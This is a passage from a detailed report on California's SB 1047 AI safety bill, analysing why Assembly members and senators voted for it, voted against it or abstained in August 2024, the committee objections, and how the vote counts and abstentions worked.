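Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee and later voted aye, told Wiener in June, "I don't know that I'd use the word light touch". She preferred "reasonable". She gave several reasons of her own for supporting the bill:

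- The law usually waits until someone has suffered harm, but some harms are so catastrophic that the state should try to prevent them.
- Nobody had told her directly that the bill's definition of critical harm was wrong, so the dispute was about methods.
- Many companies that the California Chamber of Commerce represented already carried out risk assessments.
- The European Union's AI Act would demand much more of the same developers than California was proposing.

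Bauer-Kahan raised the comparison with European law to Ronak Daylami, the Chamber's witness, and asked why California's request was unreasonable. Daylami said the Chamber hadn't had time to compare the newly amended bill with the European law, though she had heard that the bill went further in some respects. Bauer-Kahan said she was no expert on the European law either, and they did not discuss it further.

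Bauer-Kahan also said that CalCompute, the public computing cluster, might be one of the most amazing things the bill would do, because it would create competition. Teri Olle, the director of a co-sponsoring group, made the same point on the day of the Assembly vote in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). CalCompute still needed money from a later state budget, so a member who voted aye mainly for this reason had no guarantee that it would be built.

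Ash Kalra of San Jose, who chaired the Assembly Judiciary Committee, gave his reasons at its hearing on 2 July. He said that he and Wiener represented San Jose and San Francisco, and that most AI innovation was happening in or between those cities. He said neither of them wanted to stifle it and that the bill struck "the appropriate balance", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). He had also read Wiener's six-page letter responding to the bill's critics. Kalra voted aye in August.

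Devon Mathis, a Republican, told the Assembly that large technology companies should play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something" (ABC News, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*). He worried about power grids and water systems going down, a concern close to the bill's clause on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* also quotes him as saying, "You have to put guardrails."

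Marie Waldron, the other Republican who voted aye, did not speak on the floor and appears to have left no public explanation. Her vote could reflect a view about AI or just her habit of voting with Democrats.

### What the bill's opponents said in committee

At least three of the 16 members who voted no, Democrat Jacqui Irwin and Republicans Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, had spoken about the bill at the June committee hearing, ten weeks before the floor vote. None of them announced a position there.

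Irwin had the most questions. She said the bill was all members had been hearing about for six months, and asked Wiener what the harm would be in waiting until the risks were better known. He replied that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media until the damage was done.

She thought the Frontier Model Division, a new state office in the bill at the time, was a good idea, but she knew from her own work on cybersecurity how hard it was to hire people with that kind of expertise. She suggested giving the office fewer tasks. Legislators removed it from the bill in August, so this concern can't explain her vote against the final text.

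Irwin also asked how long safety testing took. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and takes no position on legislation, said his impression was that it took less than ten weeks for the models then available. He estimated that testing cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, which would add a single-digit percentage to $100 million in training costs. His estimate did not include audits, legal advice or the cost of delaying a release.

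Irwin's last question was whether Jay Obernolte, a former Assembly colleague then in Congress, was working on anything similar. Wiener said he knew of nothing specific. Irwin raised waiting, hiring, cost and Congress at the June hearing, and any of these except hiring could have contributed to her no vote in August. She may also have had a reason she didn't mention.

Hoover asked the opposing witnesses what a better balance would look like, then asked Wiener to respond to their concerns. Hoover said AI had inherent risks and big benefits. It's hard to tell from this which way he leaned, because a member on either side could have said it.

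Joe Patterson's main complaint was that there had been too little time to study the changes. The committee had rewritten much of the bill, and the day before the hearing he had seen groups near his office trying to work out what the amendments did. He wanted to hear more from the companies affected. When Wiener described the bill as light-touch regulation, Patterson replied, "Nobody else has described it to me quite that way." He also wondered whether the internet would have developed as it did if California had regulated technology then the way it does now.

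But Patterson also told Wiener, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy." He thought something needed to happen and doubted that the federal government would ever act, so his no vote probably didn't come from a belief that Congress should go first.

At the Judiciary Committee in July, Patterson asked about Governor Newsom, who seemed to him to want a hands-off approach to AI. Wiener said he couldn't speak for the governor but believed Newsom wanted regulation that didn't stifle innovation. He added that the legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century. A member who expected a veto had less reason to cast a difficult vote for the bill, though Patterson didn't say this would affect his vote.

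Diane Dixon, another Republican on the privacy committee, did not speak about the bill at the June hearing. Evan Low, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Jasmeet Bains, Kevin McCarty, Avelino Valencia and Luz Rivas, the other six Democrats who voted no, appear to have left no public explanation, though one could exist in a newsletter or a comment to a local paper.

### Letters and endorsements from outside the Assembly

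By late August, members also had outside opinions to consider. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, had written to Newsom that month urging him to veto the bill if it passed. They saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nancy Pelosi said in a separate statement that the bill was "more harmful than helpful" to the goal of California leading on AI.

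KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reports that Pelosi criticised the bill again on the radio on 29 August, the day after the Assembly voted. She also rejected a suggestion, first reported by Politico, that her opposition had to do with her daughter possibly running against Wiener for Pelosi's seat in Congress. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, usually an ally of Wiener's, wrote an open letter calling for more work with industry and community groups before any legislation.

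In a letter dated 21 August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the most advanced models should be regulated at the federal level. In a letter to Newsom dated the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic had said in July that it could not support the bill without changes. Amodei's letter was not an endorsement, though some news reports counted the company as a supporter. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden" for companies like itself. This conflicted with opponents' claim that compliance was impractical or impossible, although what is feasible for a well-funded AI laboratory may not be feasible for everyone.

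Elon Musk posted on X on 26 August, two days before the vote, that it was a tough call but California should "probably" pass the bill. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other but had common ground on AI safety.

The bill's sponsors also cited public opinion. In a press release quoted in the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, they claimed that 77 percent of California voters supported the bill. The figure is hard to interpret because the quoted passage omits who commissioned the poll and what it asked. The release also lists the legislature among the bill's supporters, so the sponsors must have written it after the votes, though members may have seen the figure elsewhere before then.

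None of these letters was addressed to the Assembly, but OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary. What those lobbyists told individual members is not public.

### Should California have left this to Congress?

OpenAI argued that federal policy would be better than a patchwork of state laws. Lofgren agreed and said so again after the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

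Wiener accepted much of this. He said two days before the Assembly vote that he probably wouldn't have proposed the bill if Congress had acted, CalMatters reported. But he saw no sign that it would. He said Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s apart from a ban on TikTok, and in June he noted that the House majority leader expected nothing significant on AI. He argued that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning. Jim Wood also argued on the floor against waiting for Congress.

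Daylami made another version of the objection, that the federal government was already acting, even without Congress. The measures under discussion were a presidential executive order and guidelines from NIST, the federal standards agency. Bauer-Kahan asked which of them anyone could enforce. Daylami named none, and said the Chamber wanted to see what the federal work produced before the state decided whether to add to it. Wiener said he had modelled parts of the bill on the executive order and that people had then criticised him for it.

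Wiener's replies are a good answer to the argument for waiting for Congress, but they don't really address the concern about a patchwork of state laws. If other states followed California, developers could still face different rules in different states. Wiener said that a federal law could override the bill and that he would welcome a strong one, but until then companies would have had to follow state rules.

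### Start-ups

Y Combinator, writing on behalf of dozens of AI businesses, said the bill could "undermine competition", according to committee analyses quoted in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024). Wiener replied that the bill's cost thresholds left out most start-ups, and he was right that the final text did not directly cover most of them.

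The better argument was that the bill could hurt small companies indirectly. At the June hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company conceded that the bill wouldn't cover its model. But small companies build on large models, and the witness feared that a company's product could disappear if someone else's misuse led to the shutdown of the model it relied on.

The shutdown requirement covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, so it would not have affected a start-up running its own downloaded copy. A start-up that used the model through the developer's servers could have lost access, and Wiener's thresholds would not have protected it. How often this would have happened is unknown.

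The same witness worried about liability if an arsonist used a forecast to pick a dry day to start a fire. This case was unlikely under the final text because the forecasting model would have had to be large enough for the bill to cover it, and an arsonist can find out elsewhere which days will be dry.

### Open models

Companies that publish their models for anyone to download had a more serious complaint, because a developer can't control what people do with a model once it is out. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill would make developers less willing to release open models. He argued that researchers would then have fewer advanced models to study, and AI would become less safe. Joel Burke of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told Andrews that it would be an undue burden to make open-source developers assure the state that nobody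 would use their products in certain ways.

Bauer-Kahan believed the June amendments had dealt with part of this. She said developers would have to test a model before release but would need to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. After the August amendments, a company that spent more than $10 million modifying someone else's model could also become responsible for the result.

These changes reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A developer still had to take reasonable care before publishing a covered model, and critical harm caused by a cheaply modified copy could still count against it, depending on how a court read the unclear definition of a derivative. The standard would have been harder to meet for a company that published its model, because it could not watch for misuse and cut off customers as a company running the model on its own servers could. Supporters would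 probably say that this was the purpose, because a dangerous model is hardest to contain once people have downloaded it. No drafting change could have settled the two sides' disagreement over whether reducing that danger was worth losing open models.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took a different position from the industry. Its representative said at the June hearing that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. Bauer-Kahan, who had apparently expected opposition, said the position threw her off.

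### Blaming developers for what users do

Daylami told the June hearing that the bill punished developers for "downstream misuse", although they were only one link in the chain between a model and a harm. The weather company's witness said model builders couldn't be expected to predict every misuse. Ng made the related objection that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

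Wiener thought most of the opposition was really about liability. He answered that anyone could already sue a developer under ordinary negligence law if a model contributed to harm, though he admitted the law was probably unsettled. Existing law had no $500 million threshold and didn't limit lawsuits to the Attorney General. He said the bill's liability was much narrower, and he had refused requests to let private citizens sue under it, to require a licence, or to make developers liable even when they had acted reasonably.

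Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop lawsuits under existing law, and Wiener said it would not. The bill's liability was narrower than existing liability, but developers would have faced both.

Wiener also told the June committee that a developer that had done its safety evaluation was protected. Under the final text, however, a company that ran its tests and then released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk would have broken the law.

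Under the final text, the Attorney General could have taken a developer to court before any disaster, either over an imminent threat or to seek an injunction. Wiener had said in June that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, and KQED reported in August that the amendments had removed the power to sue over negligent safety practices beforehand, but neither was quite true of the final text.

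### Would companies leave California?

The eight members of Congress warned in their letter that companies might incorporate in other states or keep their models out of California.

Wiener told the June hearing that talk of companies leaving California was "a little bit of a red herring" because the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to companies doing business in the state wherever they developed their models. CalMatters reported that he later called the argument "tired" and said people had made the same prediction in 2018, when California adopted its data privacy and net neutrality laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, predicted that AI progress in California would keep accelerating if it became law.

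The second warning remains partly unanswered. A company can't escape the law by moving its office to Texas, but it can stop offering a model to Californians. Giving up such a large market over tests that most of the big developers said they were already running seems a strange choice, but a company unsure whether it could meet the "reasonable care" standard might still delay a release. Al Muratsuchi told the Assembly that the state needed guardrails despite the risk of developers leaving, and he was the only speaker to accept that risk and vote aye.

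### Vague wording and thresholds that would go out of date

Some of the objections in the committee analyses no longer applied by the time members voted. Dozens of business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, complained that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. Legislators replaced that standard with "reasonable care" in August. It isn't clear how many members kept up with the amendments, and some may have voted no because of the old wording.

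Mozilla and two other open-source AI organisations, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, wrote to Wiener that the definitions were still vague and that the computing thresholds would become obsolete. The final text partly addressed the thresholds by letting a state agency reset them, though Daylami had complained in June about giving a state office this kind of power. A threshold fixed by the legislature can become outdated, but letting officials change it leaves companies uncertain.

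### Acting before the risks are known

Irwin's first question in June was about the harm in waiting. Of the objections, this was the hardest to address through amendments. Lofgren similarly said that rules should rest on empirical data, and Burke thought legislators should deal with harms as they arose.

Supporters replied that this approach fails when the first harm is a catastrophe. Kagan told the June hearing that the state should not wait for an AI version of Chernobyl. Committee staff gave members a more cautious argument in July, writing in an analysis quoted by Gillmore that highly trained models can behave unpredictably and attract people with bad intentions, and that the stakes called for strict oversight.

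The two sides could agree on nearly every fact and still vote differently. Wiener told the committee that, as far as he knew, no model large enough for the bill to cover yet existed, and Kagan said that existing models did not pose these risks but the next generation might. A sceptic could hear this as an admission that there was nothing to regulate yet, while a supporter could hear it as a reason to act early, before the rules would disrupt anyone's business. How much evidence to require before acting against an unlikely disaster is partly a matter of temperament, and members on either side may have decided this long before they read the bill.

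### The 2025 vote on SB 53

These reasons can be tested against what the same members did on SB 53, a narrower bill focused on transparency that the Assembly took up in September 2025. The Journal of the California State Assembly for 12 September records the bill's second reading and the order sending it to third reading.

Twelve of the 16 members who voted no on SB 1047 were still in the Assembly that day, and all twelve answered the roll call. They were the Democrats Bains, Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia and eight of the nine Republicans who had voted no. Low, McCarty, Luz Rivas and Jim Patterson had left.

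If one of the twelve voted yes on the later bill, that would suggest they had objected to something specific in SB 1047, such as its liability rules or shutdown requirement. A no on both bills would fit better with a general view that Congress should act, or that it was too soon for any law. Neither result would prove much about one member, because the two bills differed in several ways and members can change their minds in a year.

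The comparison neither supports nor undermines any of the reasons members gave in 2024, because it does not include how each of the twelve voted on SB 53.

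## The fifteen Assembly members who did not vote

Fifteen of the 79 sitting Assembly members did not vote on SB 1047. News reports gave only the ayes and noes, but not voting had the same effect on the bill as voting no.

### What a missing vote did to the bill

SB 1047 received 48 ayes in the Assembly, seven more than the 41 it needed. It would still have passed with seven fewer, whether those members voted no or did not vote. With eight fewer it would have failed, even if the count had been 40 to 16.

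If only the votes cast had counted, not voting would have hurt the bill much less than voting no. The bill would still have passed if 31 supporters had not voted (17 to 16), but it could have survived only 15 switching to no (33 to 31). Under California's rule, a no has the same effect on the outcome as not voting, and adds only a recorded vote against a colleague. Tom Umberg, a Democratic senator, told CBS News that the system should probably change.

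The bill would have passed 48 to 31 even if all fifteen had voted no, but by not voting they made the 41 votes it needed harder to reach. When Jim Wood announced a 41 to 9 vote, 27 of the 77 members who had answered the morning roll call had not voted on the bill. Fourteen of them added their votes later, and the other 13 never voted.

### Who they were and whether they were there

The Assembly's Journal shows how these members voted on the nine bills passed between 3 p.m. and the SB 1047 vote, which helps separate those who were voting that afternoon from those who were not.

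| Member | Party | Votes on the previous nine bills | What places the member that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasha Boerner | D | 9 | Answered the morning roll call |
| Wendy Carrillo | D | 9 | Answered the morning roll call |
| Sabrina Cervantes | D | 0 | On leave, ill |
| Corey Jackson | D | 9 | Answered the morning roll call |
| Stephanie Nguyen | D | 9 | Presided over part of the debate |
| Liz Ortega | D | 0 | On leave, ill |
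| Sharon Quirk-Silva | D | 9 | Answered the morning roll call |
| Freddie Rodriguez | D | 9 | Author of the next bill |
| Carlos Villapudua | D | 7 | Answered the morning roll call |
| Phillip Chen | R | 4 | Author of the bill after Rodriguez's |
| Megan Dahle | R | 8 | Answered the morning roll call |
| Bill Essayli | R | 8 | Answered the morning roll call |
| Heath Flora | R | 8 | Answered the morning roll call |
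| James Gallagher | R | 6 | Answered the morning roll call |
| Tom Lackey | R | 6 | Answered the morning roll call |

Cervantes and Ortega could not have voted, because both were absent and legislators cannot vote remotely or by proxy. Their absences are therefore not evidence of their views on AI. Both were already on sick leave on 26 August, according to that day's floor transcript from CalMatters. In an October review of attendance, CalMatters (2024) reported that Ortega was out for ten days after gallbladder surgery and that Cervantes, according to her staff, fell ill after attending the Democratic National Convention.

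The same review found that Dahle missed 54 percent of her votes in 2024, mainly because of a stroke in January. The stroke doesn't explain her missing vote on SB 1047, since she had returned in June and voted on eight of the previous nine bills.

All 13 members who were not on leave are recorded as voting aye on the bill before SB 1047 and on the three bills after it. These votes are limited evidence that the members were present, because members can add votes after the result is announced, as 27 did on the next bill, AB 2146. Answering the morning roll call also doesn't show that a member was at a desk in mid-afternoon. On 26 August, Wood declared a quorum and then had to ask members watching from the lounge to come in.

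Still, the late votes make an oversight less likely. SB 1047 came immediately before AB 2146, so a member who returned to add an aye on AB 2146 could have added a vote on SB 1047 at the same time.

Three of the 13 appear to have been in the chamber within minutes of the roll call. AB 2146 was Rodriguez's bill, and the next one was Chen's. The Journal names a presenter for such bills only when someone other than the author presents them, so both men were probably on the floor to ask for votes. Nguyen had presided during the speeches.

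Nguyen's turn in the chair does not explain her missing vote. The transcript shows that Wood was back in the chair before the roll opened, and members can vote while presiding. Nguyen voted aye on SB 966, SB 983 and SB 984, which the Assembly took up while she was presiding earlier that afternoon. Later that day, the clerks changed both her vote and Villapudua's on AB 828, a water bill, from aye to not voting. Rodriguez and Villapudua each had further ayes removed on other bills, so at least three of the seven Democrats who were not on leave used "not voting" deliberately that day.

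### How often California legislators decline to vote

In April 2024, CalMatters (2024) published an analysis of more than a million votes that sitting legislators had taken since 2017, in committee and on the floor. Its Digital Democracy project took the data from the legislature's bill-tracking website and left out routine resolutions. The website uses the label "no vote recorded" both for members who are out sick and for members who are present but don't vote, so the figures combine absences and abstentions.

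On average, Democrats voted against bills less than 1 percent of the time and had no recorded vote 4.5 percent of the time. For Republicans, the figures were 21 percent and about 12 percent. At those rates, about three of the 60 Democrats and two of the 17 Republicans present on 28 August would have had no recorded vote on a typical bill, but seven Democrats and six Republicans had none on SB 1047.

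That comparison makes the bill look more unusual than it was, because most bills are uncontroversial and attract few abstentions. On at least three other measures that day, more members were present but did not vote. One was SB 1432, a health facilities bill, which passed 56 to 0 later that afternoon with 21 members not voting, 19 of them Democrats. Of the seven Democrats who were silent on SB 1047, only Rodriguez was also silent on SB 1432.

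A bill can fail because legislators don't vote on it. CalMatters counted at least 15 bills in 2023 that failed for lack of votes even though the no votes alone would not have defeated them, and 45 over the two-year session that ended in 2024. In spring 2024, a bill to ban non-disclosure agreements in legislative negotiations died in an Assembly committee after one Democrat voted no and five didn't vote (CalMatters, 2024).

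Scott Wiener had used the tactic himself. In 2023 he was one of four Democrats on the Senate Public Safety Committee who stopped a fentanyl bill, SB 44, by not voting. The bill had 22 cosponsors from both parties.

Lawmakers continued to miss votes after SB 1047. CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting* reported that in 2025 the average Democrat missed close to 100 of about 2,200 votes and the average Republican nearly 400. It counted at least 22 bills that failed because lawmakers did not vote.

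### Why thirteen members might have held off

None of the 13 appears to have publicly explained not voting on SB 1047, but five have talked to CalMatters about not voting in general.

The explanation with the most direct support is that members abstained as a polite way of opposing the bill. Essayli said in April 2024 that "not voting is a polite 'no'" and that he often abstained on bills he didn't support to avoid retaliation from Democrats. He pointed to Jasmeet Bains, whom Democrats briefly removed from a committee in 2023 after she cast the only Democratic vote against Governor Newsom's gas-price bill. Lackey said in 2025 that "sometimes a soft 'no' is called for" when he explained why he had not voted on a slavery-reparations bill.

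Assembly members had a practical reason not to offend a senator in the last week of a session. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, said that members abstain on colleagues' bills "because they're going to be voting on your bills, too". Wiener would be voting on Assembly bills until 31 August. But Essayli and Dahle had both voted no on SB 984, another senator's bill, a few minutes earlier. If either withheld a vote on SB 1047 out of politeness, it was probably because the objection was mild.

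Real doubt about the bill is almost as plausible an explanation. Gallagher, the Assembly's Republican leader, said Democrats shut his party out of drafting, so Republicans may agree with a bill's aim without trusting its wording. Nguyen said in 2025 that abstaining is a "responsible tool that reflects careful judgment" when a member doesn't fully support a bill. She was not talking about SB 1047, but her description would fit a Democrat who wanted some AI regulation and disliked this version.

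Some members abstain because they hope for amendments. Bains said she does this when she thinks a bill can still change. By 28 August, SB 1047 in practice could no longer be amended, and Bains voted no, consistent with that practice. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic Assembly member, said a non-vote can mean "Court me", an invitation to the author to offer something. Such bargaining could account for some of the hesitation while the roll was open and Wood kept calling for votes, but once the bill had passed, the holdouts had nothing left to trade.

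It is harder to judge whether members skipped the vote to avoid offending donors or employers, or to avoid campaign attacks. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that politicians may skip votes because a no is easier to use in an attack advertisement, though he thought this short-sighted. Either vote on SB 1047 could have alienated a useful ally. At the June hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, a representative of SEIU, the large service workers' union, spoke in support, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council and a small-business federation registered opposition. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads the California Labor Federation, said missed votes make it difficult for her group to rank legislators. A motive for not voting is therefore easy to find, but no statement or document connects it to any of the 13.

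Indifference is a poor explanation for why the Democrats didn't vote. The seven who were present cast 61 of a possible 63 votes on the previous nine bills, all of them ayes. A Democrat who didn't care about SB 1047 would most likely have voted aye again, especially when the chair asked eight times. The six Republicans left 14 of 54 votes blank on the same bills, so one more blank from each is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice. Five of the 14 were Chen's, on five bills in a row that no member opposed, and he may have been out of the room.

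Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, the three Republicans who did not vote on the bill in the Assembly privacy committee in June, all voted no on the floor. This is only weak evidence about the other 13, because the three belong to one party and the bill changed a good deal between the two votes.

Jackson's missing vote is the hardest to explain. He told CalMatters, in the October 2024 article, that California's problems need clear yes or no votes even if they upset lobbyists or colleagues, and that legislators avoid the issues "because we're afraid to make people upset". By CalMatters' count, he abstained on about 2.5 percent of votes. He did not vote on SB 1047 a few weeks before the article.

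Among the 13, Gallagher said he would support requiring members to declare abstentions formally, and Lackey would like to be able to vote "present", as members of Congress can. Nguyen thought the system needed no fixing. Colorado lists absent members separately from those who abstain, although both still count as noes. Voice of San Diego (2026) reported in August that California still recorded absences and abstentions identically and that the office of Senate leader Monique Limón had no plans to change how votes are counted.

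## The Senate's concurrence on 29 August and delivery to the governor

Because the Assembly had amended SB 1047, the Senate had to accept the changes before the bill could go to Governor Newsom. It did so without debate, less than a day after the Assembly vote.

### Twenty-five seconds on the floor

The Senate met at 10 a.m. on Thursday 29 August, with Steven Bradford, a Democrat from Gardena, presiding. SB 1047 was item 71 on the agenda, among the Senate bills that had come back from the Assembly. At the start of the session, Bradford sent two other returning bills, SB 918 and SB 1143, to the Rules Committee instead of a vote. SB 1047 went directly to the floor, where he took up 22 other returning bills first, according to the transcript from CalMatters.

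Scott Wiener's statement ran to 64 words, or about 25 seconds, compared with roughly 1,860 words of speeches in the Assembly the day before. He told senators that the Assembly had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers". He listed some of the changes, which affected civil penalties, criminal penalties and court injunctions, and used an existing state agency instead of a new one. Then he asked for an aye vote.

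This was a fair summary of most of the amendments, but it left out the main change that went against developers, the earlier start for annual audits. Senators also had a floor analysis dated 28 August, which FastDemocracy lists.

Bradford asked whether anyone wanted to discuss the bill. Nobody did, so the secretary called the roll and then called the absent members again. Bradford announced 29 ayes and 9 noes.

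None of the nine senators who voted against SB 1047 gave a reason on the floor. Such silence was normal that morning. Of the 21 bills that had already passed, only one, on collecting rainwater, had drawn a speech from anyone but its author. Some senators did speak on later bills. Minutes after the SB 1047 vote, Republicans Roger Niello and Brian Dahle, who had both voted against it, spoke in favour of Bradford's own bill on compensation for racially motivated land seizures. Later in the session Henry Stern, a coauthor of SB 1047, explained why he could not support a bill on hydrogen fuelling stations.

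### Who voted which way

The final count was 30 to 9, which FastDemocracy's history of the bill places on page 5639 of the Senate Journal. Bradford had announced 29 to 9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office used that figure in its press release. The simplest explanation for the difference is that one senator added an aye after the announcement. The transcript replaces each roll call with a bracketed note, so it does not show which of the 30 ayes would have come late.

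The parties divided as follows:

| Party | Members | Aye | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Republicans | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 30 | 9 | 1 |

Scott Wilk of Santa Clarita was the only Republican to vote aye. Josh Becker of Menlo Park was the only Democrat to vote no, and Dave Min, a Democrat from Irvine, did not vote. Eight Republicans voted no: Marie Alvarado-Gil, Brian Dahle, Shannon Grove, Brian Jones, Janet Nguyen, Roger Niello, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Kelly Seyarto.

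The press release called this "a bipartisan vote"; one Republican senator voted in favor. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists all four of the bill's legislative sponsors as Democrats.

Wilk, a Republican, voted aye and Becker, a Democrat, voted no, so the 30 to 9 total was the same as in a party-line vote with one Democrat not voting. Party still predicted the Senate vote better than the Assembly vote. Guessing aye for every Democrat and no for every Republican would have been right for 37 of the 39 senators who voted (95 percent), compared with 55 of 64 Assembly members (86 percent).

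In the Assembly, SB 1047 had received unusually few ayes. In the Senate it was an ordinary contested bill. Seven of the 21 bills that passed before it that morning had drawn between eight and ten noes:

| Bill | Subject | Announced count |
|---|---|---|
| SB 960 | Street design on state highways | 31–9 |
| SB 227 | Cash help for unemployed immigrants | 29–9 |
| SB 254 | Prisons | 29–10 |
| SB 450 | Housing | 28–9 |
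| SB 729 | Health insurance coverage | 30–8 |
| SB 957 | Health data collection | 30–9 |
| SB 984 | Construction contracts | 30–8 |
| SB 1047 | AI safety | 29–9 |

Republican senators seem to have been more willing than Republican Assembly members to vote no rather than abstain. SB 957, another of Wiener's bills, had passed the Assembly by 66 to 0 the day before, with 13 sitting members not voting, and then received nine no votes in the Senate. On SB 1047, six of the 17 Assembly Republicans did not vote, while all nine Republican senators voted. The Senate's nine no votes on SB 1047 are therefore weaker evidence of strong feeling about AI than nine would have been in the Assembly.

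### From one no in May to nine in August

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). The legislature then narrowed the bill, and the Senate concurred on 29 August by 30 votes to 9.

Only one senator voted no in May, so at least eight of the nine senators who voted no in August had voted aye or not voted in May. The ayes fell from 32 to 30, so at least two senators who voted aye in May did not do so in August. Min can account for only one of them, which means at least one senator switched from aye to no.

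The totals also suggest that in May all 32 Senate Democrats voted aye, while one of the eight Republicans voted no and the other seven did not vote. The committee votes followed the same pattern. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that all nine Democrats on the Judiciary Committee voted aye on 2 April and neither Republican voted, and that the five Democrats and two Republicans on the Appropriations Committee split the same way on 16 May. The Governmental Organization Committee passed the bill 11 to 0 on 23 April with five members not voting, and five Republicans were on that committee's list in August.

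If every Democrat voted aye on the floor in May, the bill then lost three of those votes:

- Becker went from aye to no;
- Alvarado-Gil went from aye to no, and from Democrat to Republican, over the same summer;
- Min went from aye to not voting.

Wilk's vote replaced one of the three, which gives the actual figure, 32 − 3 + 1 = 30. The remaining Republicans mostly moved from not voting to no. The match is good evidence for this account but not proof, because an absent Democrat and a Republican aye in May would have produced the same totals.

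For six senators whose position changed, there is a named committee vote to compare with the one in August:

| Senator | Party | Committee vote in spring | 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Becker | D | Aye, 16 May | No |
| Dave Min | D | Aye, 2 April | Not voting |
| Brian Jones | R | Not voting, 16 May | No |
| Kelly Seyarto | R | Not voting, 16 May | No |
| Roger Niello | R | Not voting, 2 April | No |
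| Scott Wilk | R | Not voting, 2 April | Aye |

The other nine Democrats who voted in those two committees all supported the bill again in August.

### Why opposition grew as the bill shrank

The text of the bill does not explain the extra noes well. The Senate Judiciary Committee's spring staff analysis, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), quotes the main objections senators had heard by then. A coalition of industry associations said that "hazardous capability", then a term in the bill, was a novel concept, and that the definition of a covered model took in customers who merely fine-tuned someone else's. They also warned of a patchwork of state rules. By August the final text used "critical harm" instead, and the $10 million floor excluded most fine-tuning. Only the objection about a patchwork was as strong as before, and it had applied just as much in May.

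The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that the bill treated models built on existing ones more favourably than new ones, which it thought would entrench the biggest developers. The group praised CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

The number and prominence of the opponents had changed more. The spring analysis lists about 40 organisations in support and nine against. All nine were business or trade associations, and no AI company is listed as an opponent under its own name. By the end of August, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had come out against the bill, giving senators more reason to pay attention to it than they had in May.

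The stage of the process probably mattered too, at least for Republicans. In May, the Assembly still had three months to amend the bill, so a senator with doubts could withhold a vote and wait to see the changes. At concurrence, senators could only accept or reject the final text. A senator could therefore have gone from not voting to voting no without changing their mind about the bill. This explanation fits Becker less well, since he had voted for the bill in committee.

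### Becker, Min and Wilk

Becker was not generally opposed to regulating AI. He authored SB 942, on labelling AI-generated content, and presented it to the Senate that same morning. It passed by an announced vote of 34 to 2, and SB 1047 came up six bills later.

Becker's district covers parts of San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, including much of Silicon Valley, and companies there had lobbied against the bill. They may have influenced him, but five legislators from neighbouring or overlapping districts voted aye. In the Senate, these were Dave Cortese of San Jose and Aisha Wahab of Hayward, whose districts both take in parts of Santa Clara County, and Wiener, who represents part of San Mateo County. In the Assembly, they were Marc Berman and Diane Papan, whose districts overlap with Becker's.

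Becker's aye on 16 May may also not have been an endorsement of the bill. The Appropriations Committee mainly considers what bills will cost the state, and members can vote to send a bill to the floor before deciding whether they support it. If Becker did that, his view may have changed little over the summer. Nothing he said on the floor on 29 August helps to decide between these explanations.

Min did not vote on SB 1047 but had voted earlier that morning on SB 960, when Bradford announced a count of 31 to 9, which accounts for all 40 senators. On the bill just before SB 1047, 39 senators voted. Min may have stepped out for a few minutes or chosen not to vote.

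Min came from Orange County, where no Assembly member had voted for the bill the day before. A local explanation is less convincing because the county's other Democratic senators, Tom Umberg of Santa Ana and Josh Newman of Fullerton, both voted aye. Umberg did so although Avelino Valencia, whose Assembly district included part of Santa Ana, had voted no.

Wilk did not explain his vote on the floor either. He was vice chair of Judiciary and Governmental Organization, the two Senate committees that examined the bill's policy, and on the August lists he was the only Republican on both. He probably had more chances than any other Republican senator to hear the arguments, although Niello had heard them in Judiciary and voted no.

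### How a bill passed in August could wait a month

The Senate vote ended the legislature's work on the text. Staff then had to check the final version and print it, a step called enrolment, before the Senate could send it to the governor. FastDemocracy gives these dates:

| Date (2024) | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill and returns it to the Senate |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments |
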